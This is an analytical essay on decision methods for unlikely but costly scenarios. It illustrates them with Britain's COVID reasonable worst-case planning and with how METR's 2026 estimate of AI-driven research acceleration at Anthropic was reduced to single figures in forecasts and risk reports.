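
A forecaster who gives a fast case a 10% chance will say that it probably won't happen. A risk assessor may spend most of a report on the same case, because being unprepared for it would do so much harm. These positions are compatible, since the forecaster is describing what is likely and the assessor is working out what people should be ready for. If a publisher doesn't label which purpose a variant serves, some readers take a planning case as a prediction, and others hear that it is unlikely and ignore it.

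### When an unlikely case decides the matter

Suppose an agency must decide now whether to prepare for AI that can do a certain job. Its costs, in millions of pounds, depend on when that AI arrives:

| | Fast case | Central case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 60 | 20 | 0 |

The standard method is to compare expected costs, multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up the results. If the central case has a 30% chance and the fast case has a chance f, waiting has an expected cost of 60f + 20 × 0.3, or 60f + 6. That exceeds the cost of preparing, which is 10, once f is above 4 ÷ 60, or about 7%. An agency that gives the fast case 10% and the slow case 60% should therefore prepare, even though the money will probably be wasted.

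The agency doesn't need precise probabilities to use this method. If it thinks the central case is at least 50% likely, preparing is no more expensive than waiting, however likely the fast case is. If it rules out the central case, preparing is cheaper only if the fast case is more than 17% likely.

Expected cost works less well when the worst loss is enormous. If waiting cost 6,000 in the fast case instead of 60, the threshold would fall to about 0.07%, and the decision would depend on whether the true chance was 0.05% or 0.1%, a difference no AI forecaster can detect. The method also treats a 10% chance of losing 60 as equivalent to a certain loss of 6, which makes sense for an agency that takes many such risks but not for one that could not survive losing 60.

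Under the minimax regret rule, the agency chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which doesn't require probabilities. An option's regret is its cost minus the lowest cost available in the same case. Waiting has a regret of 50 in the fast case, 10 in the central case and 0 in the slow case. Preparing has a regret of 10 in the slow case and 0 in the others. The largest regret is 50 for waiting and 10 for preparing, so the agency prepares.

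The rule ignores how likely each variant is, so it gives the same answer even if the fast case has a one-in-a-million chance. The result also depends heavily on which variants the publisher chose. Without the fast case, the largest regret would be 10 for both options, and the rule would rank them equally.

Adding an option nobody wants can also change the choice between the other two. Suppose the agency could also invest in a business that loses 100 in the fast case, loses 60 in the central case and earns 45 in the slow one. The best result in the slow case is now a gain of 45, so the regret there is 55 for preparing and 45 for waiting. Across the three cases, the largest regrets are 55 for preparing, 50 for waiting and 90 for investing. Under the rule, the agency should now wait instead of preparing, although the costs of both are unchanged.

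Robust decision making begins with Lempert and colleagues' search for the scenarios in which a plan does badly. Analysts then change the plan to cope with those scenarios, and repeat the search until the decision-maker can accept the weaknesses that remain.

In the example, waiting does badly in the fast case and preparing wastes money in the slow one. So the analysts might suggest spending 3 now on groundwork and another 9 in six months, unless AI progress by then points to the slow case. If the agency judges that progress correctly, this staged plan costs 12 in the fast and central cases and 3 in the slow one, and its largest regret is 3.

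The analysts then look for the new plan's weakness, which is that the agency might mistake the fast case for the slow one and lose 63. If the fast case has a 10% chance and the central case 30%, the staged plan still has a lower expected loss than preparing now, provided the agency would make that mistake less than two-thirds of the time. If the fast case has a 20% chance, that limit falls to about a quarter. The mistake is a real risk because, in the running example, the fastest and slowest rows differ by only a factor of 2.2 after six months of progress.

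This is the most useful of the three methods when a plan can change later, but it takes much more work, and analysts can bring probabilities back in without noticing. For example, calling a plan 90% safe because it does well in 90 of 100 runs treats the runs as equally likely, when the analysts chose them to cover a range. The procedure also can't determine how much a decision-maker should pay to remove a weakness.

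### Britain's reasonable worst case

British emergency planners have long separated planning cases from forecasts, at least on paper. For each major hazard, the government describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of that hazard, so that hospitals, councils and emergency services know what they should be able to cope with.

*COVID*, an article by a writer with access to the planning assumptions, reports that the February 2020 scenario for the new coronavirus had up to 80% of the population infected, half of them with symptoms. In a country of about 67 million people, that is up to about 27 million with symptoms. A hospital manager could use that figure to plan beds and staff. But the documents were labelled "officially sensitive" and circulated among health authorities, so most of the public could not see the figure alongside its purpose.

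SPI-M-O, the government's pandemic modelling group, produced a new version, *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 30 July 2020* (2020). SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, agreed it. In August, the BBC programme Newsnight reported that a reasonable worst case prepared for the government included about 85,000 deaths over the winter, and repeated the document's warning that this was a scenario, not a prediction. The UK had recorded roughly that many further deaths by the end of March 2021, so anyone who had taken "worst case" to mean "this won't happen" would have been wrong.

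The scenario also misled some of the experts who used it. The philosopher Birch (2020) argued from SAGE's minutes and papers that the group relied too heavily on one specific set of worst-case assumptions in early 2020, and that this led to harmful delays. Birch did not think that SAGE had been too relaxed about the danger.

A case that is pessimistic about one thing can still delay planners if it is too optimistic about another. Suppose they assume that most people will catch a disease and that infections will double every five days, when the actual doubling time is three days. Six doublings will take 18 days instead of 30, so the planners will have 12 fewer days than they think. Their pessimistic assumption about the final number of infections won't help them see how soon they have to act.

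The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, also criticized the use of single scenarios. Its *Module 1* (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and had planned more for dealing with the effects of a disease than for stopping its spread. It recommended replacing single reasonable worst cases with a wider range of scenarios that also considered prevention. One reason for a wider range is that the government's 2017 public risk register expected a new infectious disease other than pandemic flu to cause up to 100 deaths, while COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Hallett's later report on the government's decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), called February 2020 a lost month.

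These are good reasons to keep planning for bad cases, and to plan for several of them. An AI company that prepared only for a sudden jump in capability could be as unprepared for a theft of its models as Britain was for a coronavirus. Printing a scenario's purpose and probability together would also help, as in "for planning security: we give this about a 10% chance". But a label can't make people act on a scenario, and even the climate negotiators in Paris moved only part of the way towards the projections they were shown.

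### How a range became one number

The difference between a best guess and a plausible extreme matters in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

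Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

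METR's overall range also reflects evidence the public can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain as well.

In their November revision, Lifland and colleagues quoted METR's range in the opening paragraph, but carried only 1.7, their estimate of the speed-up due to AI, into their model. One way to take 80% of a doubling is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4:

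| Overall pace | Speed-up due to AI | Speed-up of researchers needed | Illustrative date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 2 times | February 2028 |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 6 times | September 2027 |
| 3 times | 2.4 times | 15 times | June 2027 |

The dates come from a deliberately simple calculation. Suppose that in November 2026 a Superhuman AI Researcher was 20 months away at the old pace of progress. At twice that pace, it would take 10 months and arrive in September 2027, one of the dates Lifland and colleagues also got by extending a trend. At 1.3 times the old pace, it would take 15 months and arrive in 2028. Lifland and colleagues' headline prediction of 2027 requires a pace at least about 1.5 times the old one, and METR's estimate using all developers' models was 1.4.

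The calculation probably understates the difference between the two ends. If progress has sped up by less than METR thinks, today's AI is probably also less capable of research, so more than 20 months of progress remain. If progress has sped up by more, further automation could speed it up again before the milestone is reached.

The column on researchers follows the reasoning in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI systems improve through better software and more computing power for training. If each contributed half of past progress and only software has sped up, then software must be improving about 2.5 times as fast as before (2 × 1.74 − 1) to make overall progress 1.74 times as fast. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by a factor of about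 6, the square of 2.5.

That calculation applies to the start of a speed-up. Cotra expects later discoveries to need more work and so estimates that AI would now have to speed up researchers by roughly 10 times to double overall progress. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff reported informally.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts those reports, which came from emoji reactions to polls on the messaging service Slack. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

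(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

In this model, making researchers seven times faster is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 7^(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 11. A company with an AI that does this would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up the AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that is equivalent to making researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison is with an older AI rather than with none, so it understates the full effect of AI, and OpenAI's staff may benefit less than Anthropic's. Still, the two companies' answers imply speed-ups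 near opposite ends of METR's range, or outside it. A forecast that starts from 1.7 does not reflect that disagreement.

The 80% share is also in dispute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that growth in computing power for experiments remains a possible explanation. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would have good reason to buy more of it. When Tadepalli allows for this growth, AI's share falls below 50%. If the share were exactly 50%, an overall pace of 2 would imply that AI speeds up progress 1.4 times, and a 1.7-times speedup would require an overall pace of 3.

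Part of this argument is about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also indirectly caused the acceleration that came from the extra computing power. Someone forecasting what happens if companies keep spending could reasonably credit that acceleration to AI. Someone asking whether limits on computing power would slow progress should count it separately, as Tadepalli does.

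Like Lifland and colleagues, Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, carries forward a single figure. Its argument that a shortage of computing power won't hold back research early on relies on a speed-up of about 2 times "from more labour", which is METR's central estimate with all of the acceleration credited to labour. The argument would be much weaker at the low end of the range.

The low end would also have surprised fewer people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The choice of 1.7 therefore greatly affects how far forecasters should revise their views.

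One remedy is to run the model at 1.2, 1.7 and 2.4 and publish all three dates, but it is better to weight the runs by how well they fit METR's evidence. Selecting only those near 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as an exact measurement. Suppose a model gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 and a 96% chance to one of 1.2, and METR's findings were six times as likely if 1.7 was true. The odds would move from 4:96 to 24:96, giving 1.7 a 20% chance, whereas selecting only the runs near 1.7 would give it 100%. Forecasters who no longer trust the model, as was the case for Lifland and colleagues, can start from different odds, but they still need to allow for error in METR's estimate.

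A risk assessor deciding how soon Anthropic must protect its models from theft may reasonably plan for a pace of 3, since METR considers that pace plausible and late protection could be useless. The assessor should label 3 as a planning assumption, or readers will quote June 2027 as the forecast.

### Risk reports by AI developers

This distinction matters in practice for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to it, and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's range runs from well below that threshold to well above it.

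Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gave too little attention to the pessimistic case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind the conclusion was small, and its questions were too coarse. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. By November, METR thought this speedup had probably happened.

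In the next report, published in August and covering models up to July 15, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

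"Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarized the best guess, but readers checking a safety threshold also needed to know that Anthropic might already have crossed it. METR called this plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), while agreeing that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", with less conviction than before because models had outgrown its best tests, according to a reader's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company did not give separate ratings for a speed-up below 2 and one above it. Anthropic's report does cover both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to what other companies' models already pose, which Mowshowitz welcomes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That split helps readers judge Anthropic's contribution, but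 not how much the rating depends on the speed-up being below 2.

Anthropic could have given the missing information in one sentence: "We think AI is speeding up our progress by slightly less than a factor of two, but it could be more, and we rate the risk as low in either case." If Anthropic had believed that the risk would be higher above a factor of two, it would have needed to publish two ratings, and readers would have known that the first would not apply if the estimate of 1.97 was slightly too low.
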